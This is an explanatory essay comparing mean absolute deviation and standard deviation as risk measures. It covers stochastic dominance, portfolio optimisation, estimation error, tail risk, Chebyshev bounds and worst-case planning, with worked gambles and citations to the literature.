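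## Do the two measures lead to different choices between risky options?

A mean-risk rule scores each option by its expected value minus a constant times its spread, and picks the option with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{spread}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is the amount of expected gain that a person will give up to avoid one unit of spread, measured by either the SD or the MAD. Switching measures can change which option the person chooses, but only if the options' distributions differ in shape or the person does not adjust the penalty.

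### When the choice of measure doesn't matter

If the returns of a set of shares are jointly normal, every portfolio of those shares also has a normal return. Each portfolio's MAD is then 0.80 times its SD, so the portfolio with the smallest SD also has the smallest MAD.

Switching from the SD to the MAD still requires converting the penalty. Suppose two funds have normally distributed returns, one with a mean of 8% and an SD of 20%, the other with a mean of 5% and an SD of 10%. If an investor scores each fund by subtracting 0.35 times the SD from the mean, the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, which favors the second fund. Subtracting 0.35 times the MAD instead gives 2.4 and 2.2, which favors the first. Multiplying the penalty by 1.25 restores the original scores. An investor who confuses the two measures could therefore pick the wrong fund even when returns are normal.

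Fat tails alone don't make the measures disagree either. If returns follow a joint t distribution with three degrees of freedom, every portfolio has an SD/MAD ratio of 1.57. The conversion factor is different, but both measures still rank the portfolios in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the ratio varies between options.

### A free lottery ticket

Suppose someone offers you a free ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. You can't lose, so you should take it. The ticket's mean is $1, its SD is $9.95 and its MAD is $1.98. Turning it down has a mean and a spread of zero, so it scores 0. With a penalty of half the spread, the ticket's scores are

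$$\text{SD rule: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(9.95) = -3.97, \qquad \text{MAD rule: } 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.98) = +0.01$$

The SD rule rejects the ticket, even though it is a free gain, while the MAD rule narrowly accepts it. A penalty of 0.5 is stricter on the SD than on the MAD, but this doesn't explain the rejection. With an SD penalty of 0.4, which is equivalent to a MAD penalty of 0.5 for normal data, the ticket still scores −2.98.

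A lower penalty only moves the problem to tickets with longer odds. A ticket that pays $1 with probability $p$ has a mean of $p$ and an SD of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the SD rule rejects it whenever

$$p < \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

For any penalty above zero, some chance of winning is small enough to meet this condition. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because the mean and the SD are both proportional to it. The ticket's MAD is $2p(1-p)$, so the MAD rule rejects it only if $p < 1 - 1/(2\lambda)$, which is impossible when $\lambda$ is 0.5 or less.

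| Penalty $\lambda$ | The SD rule rejects free tickets with a chance of winning below | The MAD rule rejects free tickets with a chance of winning below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | none |
| 0.25 | 6% | none |
| 0.5 | 20% | none |
| 0.75 | 36% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

### Why half the MAD is safe

The MAD is twice the average shortfall below the mean, so subtracting half of it from the mean subtracts exactly that shortfall. This is the same as replacing every outcome above the mean with the mean itself and then averaging:

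$$\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{MAD} = \text{average of } \min(X, \mu)$$

For the ticket, $\min(X, \mu)$ is $1 when it wins and $0 when it loses, which averages one cent.

If option $X$ pays at least as much as option $Y$ in every case, its mean $\mu_X$ is at least as high as $\mu_Y$, so the smaller of $X$ and $\mu_X$ is never below the smaller of $Y$ and $\mu_Y$. The average of the first is therefore at least as high as the average of the second, so $Y$ can't get the higher score. The same is true for penalties below one half, because the score is then a weighted average of the mean and $\mu - \frac{1}{2}\text{MAD}$, and neither can be higher for $Y$.

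The limit of one half is easy to get wrong. *MAD Risk Parity Portfolios* (Ararat, Cesarone and colleagues, 2021) states that one can subtract the whole MAD from the mean and still never favour an option that is worse in every case. The proof assumes that no outcome is further from the mean than the lowest one. That assumption fails for the ticket, whose lowest outcome is $1 below its mean and whose prize is $99 above it. Subtracting the whole MAD gives the ticket a score of −0.98, which ranks it below a certain $0 even though it never pays less than that.

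### Stochastic dominance

Few real choices are as clear as whether to take a free ticket. Stochastic dominance extends the idea of "worse in every case" to compare other options without a penalty for risk. One option dominates another in the first degree if, for every target, it is no more likely to end up at or below that target, and it is less likely to for at least one. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the dominant option.

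One option dominates another in the second degree if its average shortfall below a target is never larger, whatever the target, and is smaller for at least one target. The shortfall counts as zero when the outcome reaches the target. Every risk-averse person who prefers more to less should choose the dominating option. For example, a certain $5 dominates a coin flip for $0 or $10 in the second degree, but not in the first, because only the flip can pay more than $5.

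Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved that a mean-risk rule with a penalty of up to half the MAD never gives a dominated option the higher score. The previous proof needs only a small change. If $X$ dominates $Y$ in the second degree, the average of $\min(X, t)$ is at least that of $\min(Y, t)$ for every target $t$, and $\mu_X$ is at least $\mu_Y$. Lowering the cap from $\mu_X$ to $\mu_Y$ can't raise an average, so

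$$\text{avg}\min(X,\mu_X) \;\ge\; \text{avg}\min(X,\mu_Y) \;\ge\; \text{avg}\min(Y,\mu_Y)$$

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński state the result for semideviations, which measure shortfalls below the mean and count outcomes above it as zero. The absolute semideviation is the average shortfall, which is half the MAD. The standard semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall. Both are safe with a penalty of up to 1. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* extends the result to higher powers of the shortfall.

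So squaring alone doesn't make a rule reject free gains. The ticket's standard semideviation is $0.995, so even with a penalty of 1 its score is still positive, at half a cent. The SD rule rejects the ticket because the SD also squares the distance to the prize. The MAD includes the prize too, but distances above and below the mean always balance when weighted by probability, so the MAD stays in proportion to the average shortfall.

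If all the options have symmetric distributions, the SD rule never contradicts second-degree dominance as long as the penalty is below 1. For other distributions, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński found that any penalty below $1/h$ avoids contradictions if no outcome is more than $h$ SDs above its option's mean. The ticket's prize is 9.95 SDs above the mean, so the limit is 0.1005, which is exactly the penalty at which the SD rule starts to reject the ticket.

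Ordinary share portfolios rarely have such lopsided returns. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 study of more than 900 portfolios of randomly selected US securities, in which choices based on the mean and variance were similar to those based on second-degree dominance. The main difference was that the mean-variance approach kept some portfolios with low returns and low variance that the dominance test eliminated. The problem is more serious for options with a small chance of a very large gain, such as a stake in a start-up.

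Rules based on the SD are also common outside finance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) calls the mean and SD the "ubiquitous" pair in machine learning. It lists the SD as inconsistent with second-degree dominance and the absolute semideviation as consistent with it.

### When the MAD rule misses a large risk

The MAD rule can also fail to distinguish a better bet from a worse one. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare two bets with a mean of zero. The first wins or loses 20 with equal chance. The second wins 1,000 with a probability of 1%, loses 1,000 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a MAD of 20, so the MAD rule ranks them equally, whatever the penalty. Yet the first bet dominates the second, so every risk-averse person should prefer it. The SD does differ between the bets, at 20 for the first and 141 for the second.

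Ogryczak and Ruszczyński suggest using the SD to break such ties. This works because a dominated option can tie with the one that dominates it only when their means are equal, and the dominated option then always has the larger SD.

A tie-breaker doesn't help with near-ties, though. If the second bet paid one cent more in every case, its MAD would still be 20 and its mean would be one cent higher, so someone using the MAD rule would choose it. This choice would not violate second-degree dominance, because the second bet would have the higher mean. But few people would accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000 for an extra cent. Someone using the SD rule with a penalty of 0.5 would choose the second bet only if it paid about 61 more in every case. The MAD rule is therefore more dangerous here for anyone who would be ruined by losing 1,000.

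### Konno and Yamazaki's portfolio model

Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio model finds the mix of shares with the smallest variance for a given expected return. In its usual form, it needs the variance of every share and the covariance of every pair, about half a million numbers for 1,000 shares. The variance contains products of the portfolio weights, so the problem is a quadratic programme, which was slow to solve at that size on the computers of the time.

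Konno and Yamazaki (1991), in *Mean-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Optimization Model and Its Applications to Tokyo Stock Market*, replaced the variance with the MAD. Let $x_i$ be the fraction of the money in share $i$, $r_{it}$ the share's return in period $t$, and $\mu_i$ its average return over $T$ periods. An absolute value isn't linear, but one extra variable $d_t$ per period gets around this:

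$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_t \ge \sum_i (r_{it}-\mu_i)x_i, \quad d_t \ge -\sum_i (r_{it}-\mu_i)x_i$$

The fractions must also add up to 1 and give the required expected return. If the portfolio is 2 points below its mean in some period, $d_t$ must be at least −2 and at least 2. Minimising lowers $d_t$ to 2, the absolute deviation. The problem is now linear, so a computer can solve it by linear programming.

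Konno and Yamazaki reported that using mean absolute deviation made it possible to optimise portfolios of more than 1,000 stocks in real time. On historical data for the 225 stocks in Japan's Nikkei index, their portfolio was "quite similar" to the one from Markowitz's model, which uses standard deviation, and took a fraction of the time to find. The similarity suggests that the choice of measure made little difference to what an investor would have bought.

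The speed advantage soon shrank. Konno and Suzuki (1992), in *A Fast Algorithm for Solving Large Scale Mean-Variance Models*, used a similar method for the variance. They added one variable per period and used the squares of those variables instead of the full covariance matrix, so computing time grew only slowly with the number of shares.

### Estimation error

Because the model uses past returns, the portfolio it selects may not have the smallest spread in future. Simaan (1997), in *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection*, argued that the MAD model is more prone to this error because it ignores the covariance matrix, and that the extra error outweighs the model's benefits. The variance model's advantage was greatest for investors with a low tolerance for risk and when there were few observations relative to the number of shares.

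Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, confirmed this with simulated returns. All their shares were independent and normal with the same SD, so the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. They optimised portfolios on $T$ simulated periods for $N$ shares and compared the true risk of the result with that of the best portfolio. For the variance, the ratio averages

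$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - N/T}}$$

in large samples. With 100 shares and 500 days, the "optimal" portfolio is 12% riskier than simply holding equal amounts. As the number of shares approaches the number of days, the error grows without limit.

The MAD portfolios did worse at every ratio of shares to days. Minimising MAD is a linear programme, so the solution usually lies at a corner of the region of possible portfolios, and a small change in the data can make it jump to a different corner. Variance has smooth, curved contours, so the minimum-variance portfolio shifts gradually. *A Reformulation of a Mean-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Optimization Model* shows that a corner solution also need not contain more than $T + 2$ shares, where $T$ is the number of periods in the data. For five years of monthly data, that is 62 shares, even if thousands are available.

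The difference is small when data are plentiful. With 10 shares and 500 days of data, standard theory for fitting lines by squared and absolute errors implies that estimation error adds about 1% to the risk of the variance portfolio and 1.6% to that of the MAD portfolio. Kondor and colleagues simulated only normal returns, which favour squared deviations, and allowed unlimited short selling (betting on falling prices), which most investors can't do. They expected optimised portfolios to remain unstable with fat-tailed returns, but did not test whether the MAD would still be the worse choice.

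### Performance on new data

Tests on real markets avoid the assumption of normal returns. *A new behavioral model for portfolio selection using the Half-Full/Half-Empty approach* (2023) compares the portfolio with the smallest variance to the one with the smallest MAD in three stock markets. Each portfolio was chosen using the previous 500 days of data and then held for 20 days. Ararat and colleagues ran the same kind of test on funds that track emerging markets and on a mix of commodities and Italian government bonds. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios, defined here as the average return divided by the SD of returns. Those for the three stock markets were converted from daily ratios.

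| Data | Years tested | Smallest variance | Smallest MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones (28 shares) | 12.8 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NASDAQ 100 (54 shares) | 12.8 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| FTSE 100 (80 shares) | 12.8 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Emerging-market funds (24) | 2.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Commodities and bonds (11) | 4.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The MAD portfolio did better on two of the five data sets and worse on three. Luck could explain most of these gaps. If the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference in Sharpe ratios is about 0.09 over 12.8 years and 0.22 over 2.2 years. Only the FTSE gap, which favours the variance portfolio, is at least two standard errors.

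The two portfolios' risks were even closer than their Sharpe ratios. In the three stock markets, their daily SDs were equal to the nearest 0.1 percentage point. For the emerging-market funds, the portfolio with the smallest past MAD even had a lower SD on new data (8.0% a year) than the one with the smallest past variance (8.2%).

Torrente and Uberti (2025), in *The reasons why maximum diversification is better than minimum risk*, ran a broader test on US and European data. They used estimation periods of 20 to 240 days for daily returns and accounted for trading costs. They built portfolios that each minimised the variance, the MAD or one of two measures of extreme loss. The results were so similar that they concluded the choice of measure "does not appear to be fundamental". All the minimum-risk portfolios were unstable. Portfolios that maximised diversification instead were usually less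 risky on new data, even by the measure that the minimum-risk portfolios had minimised.

*Portfolio optimisation using alternative risk measures* (Lorimer, van Schalkwyk and Szczygielski, 2024) reports the most favourable recent result for the MAD. It compared 140 strategies for investing in global indices from 2012 to 2022, and found that strategies based on unsquared deviations outperformed those based on squared ones. The comparison is harder to interpret because the strategies maximised return per unit of risk rather than minimising risk. Dividing the return by the variance instead of the SD gives a different portfolio, although both describe the same spread.

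The formulas printed by Lorimer and colleagues also appear to contain errors. The MAD formula subtracts the average squared return instead of the average return, which hardly matters for daily data because both are tiny. The absolute semideviation formula takes the square root of the same quantity, but the correct value is half the MAD and would lead to the same portfolios as the MAD. Lorimer and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 comparison of 11 risk measures on more than 2,000 US stocks, in which no measure clearly dominated.

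### Forecasting volatility

Absolute returns have a clearer advantage in forecasting. *Predicting Volatility* (Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov, 2006) tested how well past returns predict the future volatility of shares. The best predictor was the daily sum of absolute five-minute returns, which predicted volatility better than the sum of squared returns both in the data used to fit the models and in new data. Future volatility was itself measured by squared returns, so one might have expected past squared returns to predict it best.

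*Why Do Absolute Returns Predict Volatility So Well?* (Forsberg and Ghysels, 2007) offers a theoretical explanation. Absolute returns are more persistent than squared returns, meaning that a high value today is a better sign of high values to come. The paper also examines the role of sudden price jumps.

Jumps matter because they raise a measure based on squares much more than one based on absolute returns. A US trading day has 78 five-minute periods. If the price moves by 0.1% in each, the absolute returns add up to 7.8%, and the square root of the sum of squares is 0.88%. If one of those moves is instead a 2% jump after a news report, the absolute sum rises by 24% to 9.7%, while the figure based on squares rises to 2.2%, about two and a half times its earlier value. The higher figure correctly describes how much the price varied that day. But if the news has no lasting effect, the next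 day will be as calm as usual, and a forecast based on squares will be much too high.

These results concern which data to use in a forecast, not which measure to use in a decision. A risk manager can predict next month's SD from absolute returns and then use the additivity of variance to calculate the risk of a whole portfolio.

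## When is the less outlier-sensitive measure the safer choice?

A price jump affects absolute returns less, but this is an advantage only if the jump is of little use for predicting the future. For most decisions, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether an extreme value is an error in the data or a real event that can happen again. A temperature change of −2,300 degrees is a faulty reading and is useless for predicting tomorrow's temperature. But investors lost real money when US share prices fell by about a fifth in one day in 1987, and a similar loss could happen again.

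Taleb argues that a measure may stay the same after an extreme event because it contains no information about such events. He therefore opposes routinely removing outliers, but recommends checking whether an outlier is what traders call a "bad print", a clerical or computer error. This check usually requires knowledge beyond the data, such as that a patient can't weigh 700 kg and that a share can lose half its value overnight.

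### Where the MAD is safer

Suppose the weights of 1,000 patients are normally distributed around 70 kg with an SD of 15 kg, and a clerk enters the next patient's weight as 700 kg instead of 70. The SD rises from 15 to 25 kg, but the MAD rises only from 12.0 to 12.6 kg. Anyone who can't check the records is better off with the MAD. Tukey's contamination result is another reason to use the MAD here, since a few stray values are enough to make its estimate more precise than that of the SD.

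This protection has limits. If the clerk had typed 70,000, the MAD would have been about 140 kg. A measure's breakdown point is the share of bad values it can tolerate before they can push it arbitrarily high. Gerstenberger and Vogel give it as zero for both the SD and the MAD in large samples, about 25% for the interquartile range, and 50% for the median absolute deviation. If gross errors are likely and nobody can correct them, the median absolute deviation is the safer choice.

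The MAD also describes an ordinary day better when tails are fat. Taleb estimates that 75 to 95% of values lie within one SD of the mean in data like those from financial markets, compared with 68% in a normal distribution. In a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 82% lie within one SD and about 65% within one MAD, so the SD is well above most of the deviations people see. If every degree of forecasting error costs a heating company the same amount, its average cost is proportional to the MAD, whatever the shape of the distribution.

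When the variance is infinite, only the MAD has a finite value to estimate, but a risk manager who relies on a sample will usually underestimate it. Segers shows that in this case the errors of the sample MAD follow a lopsided stable distribution instead of a normal one, even in large samples. Most samples contain too few huge values, and a few contain far too many. With a tail exponent of 1.5, about two samples in three give a MAD that is too low. For the 80/20 rule, which has even fatter tails, about 86% of samples do.

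### Three gambles

The MAD can also hide a danger completely. Gambles A and B are the earlier pair of bets that tied under the MAD rule, with the stakes divided by 20. Gamble A wins or loses $1 with equal chance. Gamble B wins $50 or loses $50, each with a probability of 1%, and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble C wins or loses $7.07 with equal chance. The player has $20 and must stop when it is gone.

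| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | $1 | $1 | $7.07 |
| SD | $1 | $7.07 | $7.07 |
| Chance of ruin in one round | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Chance of ruin within 50 rounds | 0.5% | 33% | 67% |

Only B can ruin the player in one round, but it has the same MAD as A and the same SD as C, so neither measure is a reliable guide to ruin.

Over 50 rounds the SD does much better. By the addition rule for variances, the total has an SD of $7.07 for A and $50 for both B and C. With only $20 to lose, the player is clearly in danger from B and C and fairly safe with A. C is even more dangerous than B, because C ruins the player as soon as losses outnumber wins by three.

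All this assumes that the player knows the odds. Someone who has watched only 50 rounds of B has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of having seen no extreme result. Both measures, calculated from those rounds, are then zero, and B looks safer than A. The player would have to watch 149 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing an extreme result, and 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a loss.

Repetition matters because ruin prevents any further rounds. In Taleb's example, if 100 people each visit a casino and the 28th loses everything, the 29th can still play, but one person who goes 100 days in a row and loses everything on day 28 can't play on day 29. An average over many people can therefore be a poor guide to what happens to one person over time. A 1% risk of ruin per year becomes a 63% risk over a century. Taleb recommends judging a risk by how much it would shorten the life of a person or firm that kept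 taking it, and no measure of spread for a single round contains that information.

### Expected shortfall

Any single measure of spread mixes ordinary values with extreme ones. *A Robust Moment System Based on Absolute Deviations and Quantile Slicing* proposes separating them by measuring absolute deviations within slices of the data. Risk managers usually take a simpler approach and look only at the worst outcomes, using measures such as expected shortfall, which is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases.

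| Average loss in the | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% of cases | $1 | $1 | $7.07 |
| Worst 20% | $1 | $2.50 | $7.07 |
| Worst 5% | $1 | $10 | $7.07 |
| Worst 1% | $1 | $50 | $7.07 |

The first row equals the MAD, as it would for any symmetric distribution with a mean of zero, so one can think of the MAD as the expected shortfall over the worst half of cases. As that fraction shrinks, B goes from looking as safe as A to looking far riskier than C. Expected shortfall also distinguishes the two earlier funds with the same SD and MAD. In their worst tenth of years, one loses 9% and the other 1%.

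Expected shortfall measures extreme losses directly, but it is much harder to estimate than the MAD when it covers only a small fraction of returns, because so little data is left. The worst 1% of 1,000 daily returns is ten days. If the returns follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard error of the expected shortfall is about 22% of its true value, compared with 4% for the MAD.

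The size of extreme losses is also hard to estimate from smaller ones. Taleb says there is no typical large deviation when tails follow a power law. In a normal distribution, values more than 4 SDs above the mean are about 4.2 SDs above it on average, so the threshold is close to the average loss beyond it. For a power law with an exponent of 3, the average is one and a half times the threshold, however high the threshold is, so it is 6 for a threshold of 4 and 15 for a threshold of 10.

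Taleb proposes estimating the tail exponent and calculating the averages from it, which extends the pattern in the data to losses larger than any observed. This can be far more accurate than averaging a few extreme values, but only if the tail follows a power law. It also can't be done when the data contain no losses. For gamble B, 61% of 50-round records contain no loss, and the estimated expected shortfall for those records is zero too.

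### Stress tests

A stress test uses a scenario in place of the missing data. The player of gamble B supposes a $50 loss and finds that it would bankrupt them. This requires no probability estimate or record of past losses, but somebody has to think of the right scenario.

The worst event on record is often too mild to use as the worst case. Taleb's example is a town that builds its levees to withstand the highest flood so far. That flood was higher than any before it, so people who had followed the same rule earlier would have been flooded. If the climate doesn't change and floods in different years are independent, there is a 50% chance that the highest flood of the next hundred years will exceed the highest of the last hundred. If flood heights have fat tails, the new record may be much higher.

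Limiting the loss can be more reliable than predicting it. If the player of gamble B could pay someone to cover any loss above $10, no single round could ruin them, even if they had badly misjudged the odds. Taleb similarly advises insurers never to sell a contract without an upper limit if a catastrophe is possible.

### What each measure can guarantee

Both measures do limit how often large deviations can happen, whatever the distribution. If a share $p$ of values lies at least $t$ from the mean, those values alone contribute at least $pt$ to the average distance, so $pt$ can't exceed the MAD. The same argument with squared distances gives Chebyshev's inequality:

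$$P(|X-\mu| \ge t) \le \frac{\text{MAD}}{t}, \qquad P(|X-\mu| \ge t) \le \frac{\text{SD}^2}{t^2}$$

The limit from the SD falls faster as $t$ grows, and it is tighter than the limit from the MAD once $t$ exceeds $\text{SD}^2/\text{MAD}$. The table compares the two limits for a deviation of at least 3 when the MAD is 1.

| Distribution | SD | Limit from the MAD | Limit from the SD | True probability |
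|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1 | 33% | 11% | 0 |
| Normal | 1.25 | 33% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.57 | 33% | 27% | 4.5% |
| Gamble B | 7.07 | 33% | none (over 100%) | 2% |

For the first three distributions, the SD gives the better guarantee. For gamble B, it gives none until $t$ is above 7.07, and its limit stays higher than the MAD's until $t = 50$, where both equal the true probability, 2%.

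The limits from Chebyshev's inequality are loose because they have to hold for every possible shape of distribution. People who want a more impressive figure often assume a normal distribution. Taleb recalls that two partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management called its loss a ten-SD event after the fund collapsed in 1998. A loss that large has a probability of about 1 in $10^{23}$ under a normal distribution, while Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 1 in 100. Taleb concludes that the returns were almost certainly not normal, which is a more convincing explanation than extreme bad luck.

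For losses alone, the MAD's bound is half as large as for deviations in both directions. Only half of the MAD comes from values below the mean, so the chance of a result at least $t$ below the mean is at most $\text{MAD}/2t$. With a MAD of 1 and $t = 3$, this is 17%. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, $\text{SD}^2/(\text{SD}^2 + t^2)$, gives 15% for a normal distribution and 22% for the t distribution, so the MAD now gives the tighter bound for the fat-tailed distribution.

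*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for large enough deviations, no tighter limit than this one is possible when only the mean, the MAD and the range are known. One of its applications is radiotherapy, where doctors want to give a tumour as much radiation as possible while keeping the chance of overdosing nearby healthy tissue low.

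These guarantees hold for the true MAD and SD, which people rarely know. An observer who has seen 50 uneventful rounds of gamble B would calculate a MAD of zero and conclude that a loss is impossible.

### Planning for the worst case

A business may know the average demand for a product, roughly how much it varies, and the lowest and highest it could be, but not the full distribution. It can then choose the order quantity that does best under the worst distribution consistent with those facts. Ben-Tal and Hochman found this worst case in 1972 for a known mean, MAD and range. *Robust Optimization with Ambiguous Stochastic Constraints Under Mean and Dispersion Information* (Postek, Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2018) applied their result in modern optimisation.

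The argument applies to any cost that is a convex function of demand, meaning that its graph is straight or curves upwards. Take a possible value somewhere between the mean and the maximum, and split it into a mixture of those two with the same average. The mean doesn't change. Nor does the MAD, because distance from the mean grows in a straight line on each side. The average cost can only rise or stay the same. Doing this for every value, on both sides, leaves all the probability on the minimum $a$, the mean $\mu$ and the maximum $b$. Half of the MAD has to come from each side, which fixes the probabilities:

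$$P(a) = \frac{\text{MAD}}{2(\mu - a)}, \qquad P(b) = \frac{\text{MAD}}{2(b - \mu)}, \qquad P(\mu) = 1 - P(a) - P(b)$$

For a mean of zero, a MAD of $1 and outcomes between −$50 and $50, this gives a 1% chance of −$50, a 1% chance of $50 and a 98% chance of zero, which is gamble B. Gamble A also meets these conditions, but B is the worst such gamble for every risk-averse person.

Suppose a baker's daily orders for a particular cake range from 0 to 10, with a mean of 4 and a MAD of 2. The worst-case probabilities are then 1/4 for 0, 7/12 for 4 and 1/6 for 10. The baker has to make the cakes in advance. Each sale earns $2, and each unsold cake loses $1. Counting missed profits as a cost, the worst-case average costs are

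$$\text{0 cakes: } 2 \times 4 = 8, \qquad \text{4 cakes: } \tfrac{1}{4}(4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(12) = 3, \qquad \text{10 cakes: } \tfrac{1}{4}(10) + \tfrac{7}{12}(6) = 6$$

The baker should make four cakes. Making four costs exactly $3 on average for any distribution with this mean and MAD, because demand falls short of four by an average of one cake and exceeds it by an average of one.

A baker who knew only the mean and the range would have to plan for a worse case, with a 60% chance of no demand and a 40% chance of demand for ten cakes. Making four cakes could then cost $7.20 on average, so the baker would make ten, at an average cost of $6. Knowing the MAD halves the average cost that the baker can guarantee not to exceed. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also distinguishes the 1972 result from older limits that use only information about location.

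*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (Boonstra, van Eekelen and van Leeuwaarden, 2023) turns this into a rule for how much a shop should order. The best order is always the minimum, mean or maximum demand. In the cake example, the baker should make none if a sale earns less than a third of what an unsold cake loses, ten if it earns more than five times that loss, and four otherwise. A shop with many products and a limited budget can rank the possible purchases once and work down the list until the money runs out.

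In a test on 25 products with nine demand distributions, the rule's costs were overall only a few per cent above those of a shop that knew the whole distribution. With low profit margins the gap reached about 23% in the worst case, and with high margins it grew quickly once the budget was nearly large enough not to be a constraint. The distributions were all fairly tame, such as uniform and triangular, so the test doesn't show how the rule would perform with fat tails.

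The same shortcut doesn't work for the variance, because splitting a value into the mean and the maximum raises the variance. The worst distribution for a given variance therefore depends on the cost function. In *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple*, van Eekelen, den Hertog and van Leeuwaarden (2019) explain that this is a serious obstacle when several uncertain quantities interact, because the worst case for one depends on the others. Finding the longest possible average wait in a queue from means and variances had been an open problem for decades. They solved the version that uses the MAD instead of the variance, but didn't solve the original problem.

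Postek and colleagues choose the MAD because it makes their problem solvable. They call the MAD and the variance "equally adequate" descriptions of spread, so their results are not evidence that the MAD measures risk better. They do see an advantage when small deviations matter, as when people carry out a plan slightly inaccurately, because the MAD gives such deviations more relative weight. But they warn that it isn't the right measure for every application.

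Recent work extends the method to more complicated decisions. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) covers firms that can respond quickly to demand after placing their first order. Knowing the mean, MAD and range reduces this two-decision problem to comparing six combinations. *RobustOPT* (2026) presents a system for people and AI to build models of this kind together, and its reference derivations include the case of a known mean and a limit on the MAD. *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing* (2026) mainly covers pricing when the seller knows a mean and a variance, but it includes a theorem for sellers who know the MAD instead of the variance, with no upper limit on the uncertain quantity.

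When outcomes have an upper limit, a worst-case plan is only as reliable as the estimate of that limit. If the player of gamble B believed that no round could win or lose more than $10, the worst case with a MAD of $1 would be a 5% chance of losing $10. With $20, they would think that no single round could ruin them.

### Taleb's position

Taleb recommends the MAD, which gives extremes less weight than the standard deviation does. This seems odd, because he also insists that tail events matter most. He writes that in very fat-tailed fields the centre of the distribution is "just noise" and the information is in the extremes.

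When losses grow with the square of a move, squaring is the right way to measure the risk, as one of Taleb's own examples shows. A contract pays $1 - x^2$ each day, where $x$ is the size of that day's market move, so it earns a little on calm days and loses heavily after a big move. In one week the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and in another they are six zeros and a 5. The average move is 0.71 in both, yet the first week earns 2 and the second loses 18. Taleb uses the example to show that someone can predict the average move correctly and still go bust. But the week's result is 7 minus the sum of the squared moves, so someone who predicted the average squared move correctly would have known the result exactly.

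Taleb's position is more consistent than it first appears, because he uses the MAD to measure typical variation, not tail risk. He deals with extremes through tail exponents, limits on losses and a refusal to accept any risk of ruin. He also rejects the SD for tail risk, because its past value is a poor guide to its future value when tails are fat. This approach is reasonable, and the 50 uneventful rounds of gamble B support it, since the SD is no better than the MAD at revealing the risk there.

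The weakness is that he calls for replacing the SD with the MAD in common use but doesn't call for a separate measure of tail risk. A fund that followed only this advice would publish the same figure for gambles A and B. Its investors would lose the warning that the SD gives whenever the extremes are in the data.

### Conditions for choosing a measure

The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the safer choice if the extreme values are probably moderate errors that nobody can correct, or if the loss from a deviation is proportional to its size. It also suits anyone who wants to know how large the deviation is on an ordinary day. If the variance is infinite or too unstable to estimate, only the MAD is usable, though estimating it may still take a lot of data.

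The standard deviation is safer when the extremes are real, large deviations do more than proportional harm, and there is enough data to estimate it. It is also better for someone who faces many independent risks, because it shows how much their total will vary.

If a single outcome could be ruinous, a person should first compare the largest possible loss with the money available to cover it. Someone with $20 can turn down gamble B on that basis without calculating any measure of spread. If the largest loss is unknown, a person can try to cap it and use stress tests and expected shortfall to assess the remaining risk.
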